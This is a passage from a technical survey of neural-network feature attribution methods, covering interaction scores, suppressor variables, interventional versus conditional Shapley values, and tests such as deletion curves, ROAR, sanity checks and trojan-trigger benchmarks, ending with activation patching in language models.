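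Sarpong and Commey take pluralism further. They use the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) to show that attributions can disagree without either being wrong. Integrated gradients gives ½ and ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 with a baseline of (1, 0), and each result is valid for its own comparison. They propose that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering inputs and a definition of the output without a feature. Before reporting a disagreement, users should check that the methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the methods on those four choices, and measure how much of the difference is approximation error.

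The checks are sensible, but the principle goes too far. Occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline try different combinations of features, yet they agree exactly for a model without interactions. When Shapley values give ½ and ½, occlusion values of 0 and 0 show that the features can replace each other, while values of 1 and 1 show that they depend on each other. Someone who dismissed the disagreement as a result of the methods' choices would miss these interactions.

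### Scores for pairs and larger groups

A more direct way to address the loss of information is to score interactions separately. The expression that was −1 for the alarm and 1 for the safe is already such a score for a pair of features. A negative value here means the features duplicate each other, and a positive value means they work only together, or better together.

Researchers disagree about how to combine pair scores with scores for single features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) compares several extensions of Shapley values. An index from 1999 keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features and adds interaction scores, which breaks completeness because the scores no longer add up to the output. Shapley–Taylor indices and n-Shapley values adjust the scores to restore completeness, and they give the same results when there are two features.

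| Extension | Function | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 index | Alarm | ½ | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| 1999 index | Safe | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley–Taylor and n-Shapley | Alarm | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor and n-Shapley | Safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores in the last two rows, unlike the halves, are enough to work out the effect of every removal. For the alarm, either feature alone gives 1, and both give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For the safe, either feature alone gives 0, and both give 1.

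The same problem arises with larger groups. Suppose a safe opens only with all three keys, x₁ · x₂ · x₃, and the method scores only single features and pairs. Shapley–Taylor indices give each pair ⅓ and each single feature 0. The n-Shapley values give each pair ½ and each single feature −⅙. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but no pair can open the safe, so choosing between the two sets is much like the original choice between ways of splitting an interaction. Adding a score for the group of three solves the problem here. In general, a complete record of d features needs a number for every possible group, which makes the explanation as long as a list of all the model's outputs.

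Integrated Hessians, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends integrated gradients to pairs of features by using second derivatives, the rates at which one feature's slope changes as another feature moves. Its scores also add up to the difference in output. For the two-key safe, it gives ¼ to each feature on its own and ¼ to the pair in each of its two orders, so only half of a pure interaction goes to the pair. The method requires a function with second derivatives everywhere on the path. The alarm function has a kink where x₁ + x₂ = 1 and second derivatives of zero everywhere else, so a program that sampled them along the path would find no interaction, and the same problem occurs with ReLU networks.

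Scoring interactions also takes a lot of computation. The number of passes Integrated Hessians needs grows with the square of the number of steps, so 50 steps require about 2,500 passes. A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words and more than 166 million groups of three, which is more scores than anyone could read. Measuring each interaction in several contexts multiplies the number further.

*SPEX* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that only a few interactions matter much. It runs a language model on many masked versions of a text and looks for a small set of interactions that reproduces the outputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up designed to run the model fewer times, describes SPEX as the first robust method of this kind to handle about 1,000 features.

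On long inputs, removing the features that *SPEX* ranked highest changed the output more than removing those chosen by any method that scores each feature separately. In another test, people had marked the sentences (at most three) needed to answer each question. *SPEX* recovered these groups more often than two other interaction indices at every number of masked texts tested. In one example too long for the competing methods to run, it ranked the three marked sentences as the most important group of three. These results are good evidence that interaction scores can reveal something that single-feature scores miss. *SPEX* depends on there being few interactions, however, and agreement with human labels does not prove that the model used the sentences as people do.

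Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. For x₁ · x₂ with an input of (2, 3) and a baseline of (1, 1), the four outputs are 6, 2, 3 and 1, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. If the model outputs the logarithm of the product instead, the interaction is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0, and one number per feature is enough. In a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum, the features contribute separately to the logit but interact in the probability.

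## Whether contribution depends on the model alone or also on the data

Even when features do not interact and the contribution methods agree, people can object to the scores, because a model may rely on a feature that carries no information about the quantity being predicted (the target). *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of "important": influence on the model's output, which such a feature has, and a statistical relation to the target, which it lacks.

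Suppose the target is z. One feature measures z plus a disturbance d, and the other measures only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + d
x₂ = d

Because z and d are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, x₂ alone is useless for predicting z. But the model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. Without x₂, the best linear estimate is x₁/2, which has an average squared error of ½. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it helps by cancelling noise in another feature.

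When z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. With a baseline of zero, removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to −3 and removing x₂ raises it from 1 to 4, so the occlusion scores are 4 and −3. These scores correctly describe the model, but the −3 does not mean that a high x₂ indicates a low z, because x₂ and z are independent.

### Weights and patterns

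Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel picks up a brain signal and the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier that subtracts the second from the first gives both channels weights of equal size, although the second contains no brain signal.

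A channel that is useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In their next example, the average of the first channel differs between two experimental conditions and the average of the second does not, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

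Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's filter, the weights that extract the signal, from its pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a linear model with a single output ŷ, the pattern is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The model x₁ − x₂ outputs z. The covariance with z is 1 for x₁ = z + d and 0 for x₂ = d, so the pattern is 1 and 0. A surgeon who needs to know which tissue supports a brain function should look at the pattern. The filter matters more for a device that helps a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only has to read the signal accurately.

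*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extends this idea to deep networks. In it, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues argue that an explanation method should at least work on linear models, the simplest networks. On a linear model, the gradient returns the filter, and basic LRP multiplies the filter by the whole input, including the disturbance. The paper's PatternNet instead replaces the weights with patterns in the backward pass. PatternAttribution uses the products wᵢ · aᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight. In the example, these are 1 · 1 = 1 and −1 · 0 = 0. Multiplying these products by the output gives shares that add up to the output, as they do for any linear model without a bias.

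A neuron with a ReLU needs to cancel disturbances only in the inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute one pattern for the inputs that activate each neuron and another for those that don't. For the image classifier VGG-16, this took three to four hours on four GPUs. Each explanation then needs only one backward pass.

To test the patterns, they subtracted each neuron's estimated signal from its input and tried to reconstruct the neuron's output from the remainder. In the higher layers, estimating the signal from the weights worked hardly better than using random directions, while the patterns left much less of the output recoverable. They also replaced image patches with their average colour in order of score. The class probability fell fastest with the separate patterns, but the simple linear patterns did worse than the weights or basic LRP. The formula that solves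 the two-feature example is therefore not enough for a deep network. The patterns also reflect covariance with each neuron's output, not with the target, so suppressors are guaranteed a score of zero only in the linear case.

### Which methods give suppressors credit

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the scores that many methods produce when applied to the best possible classifier for a similar problem with two classes and correlated noise.

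| Suppressor gets a nonzero score | Suppressor gets zero |
|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME | Patterns, PatternAttribution |
| SHAP, in two versions | Shapley values of explained variance, computed from the full model |
| Permutation test, deletion of features, partial dependence plots | M-plots, FIRM |
| Counterfactual explanations (the smallest change that alters the decision) | |

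An M-plot shows the model's average output for all cases in which a feature has a given value, and FIRM measures how much this average varies. The output x₁ − x₂ averages 0 when x₂ is 3 and at every other value of x₂, so the plot is flat. A partial dependence plot instead sets x₂ to 3 in every case and leaves x₁ unchanged, which makes the average output −3.

Wilming and colleagues point out that the methods in the right-hand column all use the correlations in the data. They also warn that keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, since the suppressor can have the largest weight. Their analysis covers a linear model and a suppressor unrelated to the target. If x₂ contained a little of the signal, its correct score would be unclear.

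Independence from the target is also too simple a criterion when features interact. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone is related to the target, so scoring each by its covariance with the target would give both zero, even though together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026) make this argument in *cc-Shapley* with features that are 0 or 1, but it fails in that case because a 1 in either feature raises the expected product from ¼ to ½.

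### Conditioning does not remove the problem

If a method goes wrong because it ignores correlations between features, an obvious remedy is to account for them when removing a feature. Whether Shapley values do this depends on how the missing features are filled in. Interventional removal draws their values from the data regardless of the features that are present, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the present features. The two agree when the features are independent.

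In the example, if z and d are normally distributed, the average outputs are:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 4 | 4 | 2 |
| x₂ = 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional value for x₁ is 2 because z and d vary equally, so each accounts for half of the 4 on average. Adding x₂ first changes the conditional value by 0, and adding it second changes it from 2 to 1, so x₂ gets the average, −0.5. The two scores must sum to 1, so x₁ gets 1.5. The interventional scores are 4 and −3, the same as with occlusion.

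Conditional removal therefore reduces the suppressor's score, but not to zero. Although x₂ alone carries no information about z, it becomes informative once x₁ is known, because a large disturbance can make x₁ high even when z is not.

Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose, and 15% of patients have diabetes. With a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 97% after a breakfast with 30 units of carbohydrates and about 0.2% after one with 90. Conditional Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

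Their remedy, cc-Shapley, observes the feature it is scoring but treats the other features as if someone had set them from outside. Setting a patient's glucose to 130 would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Knowing about breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and cc-Shapley credits that gain to glucose. In a dataset of eight proteins, PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association.

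This remedy does not satisfy completeness. In the two-feature example, with x₂ as a cause of x₁, cc-Shapley gives 1.5 and 0, which add up to more than the output of 1. It also requires knowing the causal relationships between features, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge often takes expert knowledge. It doesn't apply directly to pixels. And because it fits new models of the target, it explains the relationship in the data rather than a model already in use.

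### The case for explaining the model alone

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite view. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. The relevant test is therefore to change one input without changing the others. On this view, −3 is the right attribution for x₂ because the model subtracts x₂.

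Critics' main objection to conditional removal is that it gives credit to features the model ignores. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. Interventional Shapley values assign all of this ½ to x₁, while conditional ones assign ¼ to each feature, because knowing x₂ is enough to determine x₁.

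The ignored copy is informative but unused, which is the reverse of a suppressor. Comparing the two shows that the methods differ in more than one way.

| Method | Suppressor: model x₁ − x₂ at (4, 3) | Ignored copy: model x₁ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 4 and −3 | ½ and 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.5 and −0.5 | ¼ and ¼ |
| Pattern | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
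| PatternAttribution | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The gradient and interventional Shapley values credit features that the model uses, and the pattern credits features that are associated with the target. PatternAttribution credits a feature only if it meets both conditions. Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use and that is unrelated to the target, which makes them hard to interpret for anyone trying to identify either kind of feature.

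Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of removal on linear models of artificial data and smartphone sensor data. Interventional scores came closer to the correct answer, which they defined as each weight times the feature's distance from its mean. But interventional Shapley values equal that product by construction, so the experiment cannot show which definition is right.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "changing x₂", and each side is right about the change it describes. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real features from the numbers someone enters into the model. Entering 4 instead of 3 for x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0. Raising the disturbance itself from 3 to 4 also raises x₁ to 5, so the output stays at 1. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they say in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that, for a similar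 model, intervening on the suppressor would not affect the output. They therefore question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional removal depends on the purpose. They use a bank's loan decision to illustrate being true to the model. They trained a linear model to predict default and let each applicant move up to ten features to the average, in the order of their Shapley values. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk much more than the conditional order. This result was guaranteed, because in their linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly how far the log-odds of default fall when that feature moves to its mean.

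Their example of being true to the data is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they share credit within such groups. Interventional values did about as well when applied to a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

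Chen and colleagues' resolution works for ignored copies but not for suppressors. Their gene experiment had no suppressors, which are features useful only for cancelling noise, because the response was a sum of genes plus independent noise. When a suppressor is present, the option they call true to the data still gives it a score, as the −0.5 shows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes difficulties with both kinds of removal, since conditional removal requires a model of how the features are related and interventional removal runs the original model on unfamiliar combinations of features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the score to show separately how the model uses a feature and how that feature depends on others.

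Developers usually need an explanation of the model alone. If the sensor for x₂ fails, the predictions fail too, and a developer who dropped x₂ because its pattern is zero would lose the perfect model. An attacker who can edit the inputs also needs an explanation of the model alone. A loan applicant needs one only if the features can change separately, because advice to lower x₂ achieves nothing if lowering x₂ also lowers x₁.

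Scientists looking for disease markers need to know which features are statistically associated with the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and a high score for age could lead researchers to mistake it for a marker. Haufe and colleagues propose that a nonzero score should always imply a statistical association with the target, and they cite PatternGAM and PatternLocal as recent methods that meet this condition for some nonlinear models. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for choosing a treatment, since a symptom is associated with a disease, but treating the symptom may leave the disease unchanged.

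A regulator checking a hiring model for discrimination may need both kinds of information. Suppose x₁ is a test score that adds ability z to an unfair advantage d that depends on the applicant's group, and x₂ records d. The model x₁ − x₂ uses group information, as its gradient shows, but its output is z, which is independent of d. If the regulator has x₂ removed, the best remaining estimate of z is x₁/2, which rises with d. A rule against any use of group information would prohibit the first model, while a rule against decisions that vary with group would prohibit the second.

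## What tests of attribution methods show

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real network's prediction, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They check whether the scores predict the effects of deleting parts of the input, change when the network changes, and identify planted features. Each test relies on a definition of importance, so a method can fail a test because it correctly measures importance under a different definition.

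### Deleting features in order of score

The standard deletion test for images comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They replaced the 9 × 9 square with the highest score with random pixel values, ran the network and recorded the class score. Then they did the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones damaged, until they had replaced 100 squares, or about 16% of the image. They summarised the results as the average drop over all steps:

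AOPC = [ Σ (f(original image) − f(image after k deletions)) ] / (L + 1)

The sum runs from k = 0 to L, the number of deletions. A high value means the output fell early, so the map ranked the squares well.

Samek and colleagues tested attribution methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP did best on all three, followed by deconvolution, an early method that also passes the output back through the network. On one dataset, deleting the squares with the largest gradients lowered the output less than deleting random squares did.

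The investment model shows why gradients do badly on this test. Deleting the investments in order of contribution lowers the output by $105,000 after the first deletion and $115,000 after both, for an AOPC of about $73,300. The gradient ranks the second investment first, so the drops are $10,000 and $115,000, and the AOPC is about $41,700. The gradient's slopes are exactly right, but the test measures how much the output falls when inputs are deleted. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. A gradient gives one particular direction of change, while they test for regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction.

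A test that measures the effect of removing inputs can be accused of circularity, because it favours methods that estimate the same effect. If occlusion uses the same squares and replacement as the test, its highest score is the result of the test's first step. One could even search directly for the removal order that changes the output most. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite work from 2024 that did this and object that such an order optimises the deletions instead of reflecting how the model behaves.

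Samek and colleagues, who include inventors of LRP, argue that the test does not artificially benefit their method, since LRP's conservation principle does not involve deletion. This fairly answers the suspicion that they designed the test for LRP, but the test still assumes that importance means the effect of removal.

A better reply is that even a removal method isn't guaranteed to do well on the test. The test removes features cumulatively, which is how integrated gradients overtook occlusion on Ancona and colleagues' image of a handwritten zero. Comparing scores with actual removals is ordinary validation for someone who wants to know what happens when features disappear. It becomes circular only if someone also treats a good result as evidence that removal is the right definition of importance.

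A more practical problem is that deletions can create evidence as well as remove it. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss and replaced the highest-ranked ones with the dataset's average value. The table shows the networks' accuracy after the replacement.

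| Pixels replaced | Random order | Absolute gradient | Signed gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 95.5% | 74.1% | 56.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 67.1% | 43.5% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 94.6% | 53.7% | 34.8% | 20.4% |

Gradient × input did best, as expected in a test of contribution. But random guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 22% means the deletions made many digits look like the other digit.

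When Subramanian and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with the brightest pixel value, the pattern for the signed gradient reversed, and deleting the lowest-ranked pixels hurt performance. A positive gradient means that brightening a pixel helps the correct class and darkening it hurts, so the same ranking can look good or bad depending on the replacement.

Two later changes to the deletion curve address smaller problems, but neither makes the altered images more like the images the network was trained on. Some versions change the order of removal, for example by starting with the lowest scores. A 2025 refinement adjusts the result for the original confidence, since a prediction that starts at 0.4 can fall by at most 0.4, while one that starts at 0.99 can fall by up to 0.99.

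### Retraining after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that deals with unfamiliar inputs by training new networks on them. ROAR uses the original network to score the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels (a share ranging from 10% to 90%) with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the scores.

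When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on images altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the accuracy loss in a deletion test without retraining can therefore occur because the altered images differ from the training data, not because information was lost.

Three popular methods, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values during the backward pass), did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion on all three datasets. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion or learned masks, so their results do not show whether removal methods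 would have done better.

ROAR also measures something different from an ordinary deletion test, because a retrained network can use any information left in the images, including information that the original network ignored. For example, if the original network used a feature but ignored an exact copy of it, deleting the feature need not lower the retrained network's accuracy, since that network can use the copy. ROAR and DiffROAR, the variant that Shah and colleagues used on gradients, therefore test how well scores find information in the data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is deleted.

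Cai and colleagues found another reason for the poor results. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score to the lowest, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain, even though they can be very informative. Suppose a network starts with equal logits for two classes, and a feature raises the logit for "kite" by 1 and the other by 2. The probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 27%, so the feature gets a negative score, but a retrained network could still use it to recognise kites. In one of their experiments with integrated gradients, ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores lowered accuracy to 6% below that of random deletion. Squaring also removes the sign, which probably explains part of the benefit that Hooker and colleagues got from it.

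Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead and retraining only the network's final layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They combine this with a second test that deletes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area is better, and a random ranking would score about zero.

| Network and dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with noise |
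|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | – | 72.5 | – |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | – | 20.0 | – |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | – | 21.7 | – |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

These numbers aren't fully independent evidence for integrated gradients. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win, and they cite its wins as support for the new tests. The tests also delete pixels by setting them to the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage over the plain gradient. All the methods in the comparison use gradients, so the results don't show how removal methods would perform.

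The Swin transformer result is more informative because it contradicted the expectation. One possible cause is a long saturated stretch between the baseline and the image. Another is cancellation, as in the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Both slopes are zero everywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input, so both scores are zero, although removing either feature would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the points off this line, which may be why the noisy version did so well.

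Retraining tests also give better scores to blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each photograph in a dataset of birds, neither of which used the network. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels can supply the information lost with a scattered pixel, but a rectangle removes whole parts of the bird.

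Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. A method can therefore do well on these tests mainly because its high scores form large patches.

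*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Extremal perturbations, which are learned masks with a fixed area, and Grad-CAM did much better. Both produce smooth maps, and when the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, it did as well as they did. Smoothness may therefore explain part of the advantage over integrated gradients.

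### Changing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. They then trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A method whose maps hardly change in these tests cannot help anyone find errors in the model.

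Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from gradients and Grad-CAM, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several parts of a network, the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the rankings based on signed scores had lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Looking at the map is therefore a poor way to check either method.

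The tests check whether scores depend on the model. Both sensitivities and contributions should, so a method can pass without measuring contribution. Replacing the weights of the investment model would change both slopes completely, so the gradient passes, although it ranks the two contributions in the wrong order. A method that reversed the sign of every slope would pass equally well, even though its scores would have the wrong sign.

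Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that unrelated random maps get close to the lowest possible similarity under SSIM, a common measure of image similarity that researchers use to compare the maps. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore do extremely well on these checks. Part of the gradient's good result may come from its noisiness.

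Failing a randomisation test is not conclusive either. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly when weights were randomised, but clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when image patches were replaced with blurred ones. They explain that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, changing the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should still give it a low score. In networks with skip connections, the outputs also stayed similar after some layers were randomised. These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they do not justify a map that stays the same when every weight is random.

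Test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the sanity check on this task, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, kept the network fixed and changed the class to explain. They made a map for each of an image's two most probable classes and measured what fraction of the top 5% of pixels the maps shared. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half. Grad-CAM often failed, and so did Ablation-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by the effect of removing them. Score-CAM, which runs the network on masked images, failed on only one of four architectures. Using removal instead of gradients therefore did not guarantee that a method would pass.

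The test is based on the assumption that an explanation should show what distinguishes one class from another. Contribution to a single logit doesn't necessarily show this, since the same fur can be evidence for two breeds of dog. Williamson and colleagues' own method passed in every case, which is unsurprising because it subtracts the part of the gradient that the predicted class shares with similar classes.

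### Data with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating data themselves, so that they know how each feature affects the outcome. Koenen and Wright generated data with 12 features that had additive effects, some ten times as strong as others. They trained 200 networks, computed attribution scores for 1,000 test cases per network, and measured how well each feature's scores correlated with its true effects across cases.

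The plain gradient failed, as its correlations with the true effects were scattered around zero for continuous features and strongly negative for binary features. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects well. Gradient × input did well when the effects were linear and worse when they were not.

In a second simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. Koenen and Wright picked the ten features with the largest absolute scores in each test case and counted how many of them affected the outcome, averaging over 500 repetitions. For linear effects, the gradient separated the features that affected the outcome from those that didn't almost perfectly, even with little training data. Methods that compare each case with a single average case did noticeably worse.

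The two results are compatible. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and x₁ is −1, 0 and 1 in three cases. With a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes −1, 0 and 1, but its slope is always 1, so the slope does not track the contribution. In a trained network, the slope varies slightly around 1, but mostly because of errors of fit. The slope of x₂ is always 0, so slopes distinguish the used feature from the unused one in all three cases. Contributions do not distinguish them when x₁ is 0, because both features then contribute 0.

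Koenen and Wright's first test therefore assumes that attributions should measure contribution, while the second concerns whether the model uses a feature at all. The gradient's success in the second test depends on slopes that stay away from zero. With nonlinear effects and plenty of data, Shapley-based methods designed for neural networks outperformed the gradient. They also outperformed SHAP, which runs the model on altered inputs, so the comparison did not favour perturbation over gradients in general.

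Mamalakis and colleagues built a similar test for images, using the network that judges whether circular or square frames cover more area. They trained it on 450,000 artificial images of 65 × 65 pixels, and it classified more than 99% of new ones correctly. When the network answers "circles", each pixel in a circular frame should count for the answer and each pixel in a square frame against it, with an all-zero image as the baseline. In their examples, the scores had roughly these correlations with this ground truth:

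| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP with different rules for different layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same, with scores spread evenly in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP with only positive contributions | 0.1–0.2 |

The last method found the frames but gave them all the same sign, so it could not show which ones counted against the answer. Mamalakis and colleagues note that the plain gradient cannot be compared directly with the ground truth, because it measures sensitivity. They did not test occlusion.

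The ground truth describes the task, but a network can solve the task in a way that the ground truth doesn't capture. For instance, it might rely more on the edges of the frames than on their interiors and still get almost every image right. An accurate map of that network would then correlate imperfectly with the ground truth. Training on so many images reduces this risk but does not remove it.

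### Planted triggers

Researchers can also test attribution methods on a model trained to rely on a known feature. A trojaned network, for example, gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Since the trigger causes the wrong answer, a good attribution map should highlight the trigger.

Casper and colleagues (2023) used such networks to compare 16 methods from Captum, a software library. They scored each method by its average absolute difference from a ground-truth map with value 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map of zeros, and the others almost never did.

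Casper and colleagues caution that an explanation can be informative even if it does worse than a blank map, since a person may notice the trigger even if the map highlights only part of it. Under their measure, a map does better than a blank one only if its scores on the trigger add up to more than the absolute scores everywhere else. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image, and a map assigns 0.5 to each trigger pixel and 0.05 to every other pixel. The trigger stands out because its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, but the map's average error is 0.0725, compared with 0.05 for the blank map.

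The measure therefore penalises faint noise over a large background and negative scores on the trigger. Plain gradients often have both, though a negative slope on a trigger pixel can be correct. Occlusion with a patch tends to give smooth, positive scores on the trigger and scores near zero elsewhere, which probably helped it. Still, the blank map is a weak baseline, as Casper and colleagues point out, because a map that highlighted a single trigger pixel and nothing else would beat it.

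Casper also doubts that attribution is useful even when it is accurate. Attribution maps show which parts of individual inputs matter to a model, so they do little to help people predict its behaviour on very different inputs. Casper argues that people could learn the same things by examining how the model handles a set of test examples. Casper knew of one exception, a 2022 study in which scores for words helped people write texts that fooled a language classifier, but this took a lot of human effort and was hard to scale.

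The argument is strongest against using attribution to anticipate unfamiliar failures, and weaker against using it to find the cause of a known prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of religious posts looked good on test accuracy alone, but LIME's scores indicated that it relied on header words. Someone might have found the same flaw by reading posts and deleting words by hand, but they would first have had to suspect the headers. Casper knew of no study that had compared attribution with looking through examples, which would test the argument directly.

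## Whether gradients can stand in for removal in language models

To find which parts of a language model produced an answer, researchers usually use activation patching, a form of removal that treats the model's internal components as the features. A component can be a single neuron, an attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer) or an entire layer.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should continue with "Jessica". A second prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", which makes both Michael and Jessica plausible. To patch a head, one runs the model on the second prompt and stores the head's activation (the numbers it outputs), then runs the model on the first prompt, replacing the head's activation with the stored one before the later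 layers run. The head's effect is the resulting change in the log-probability of "Jessica".

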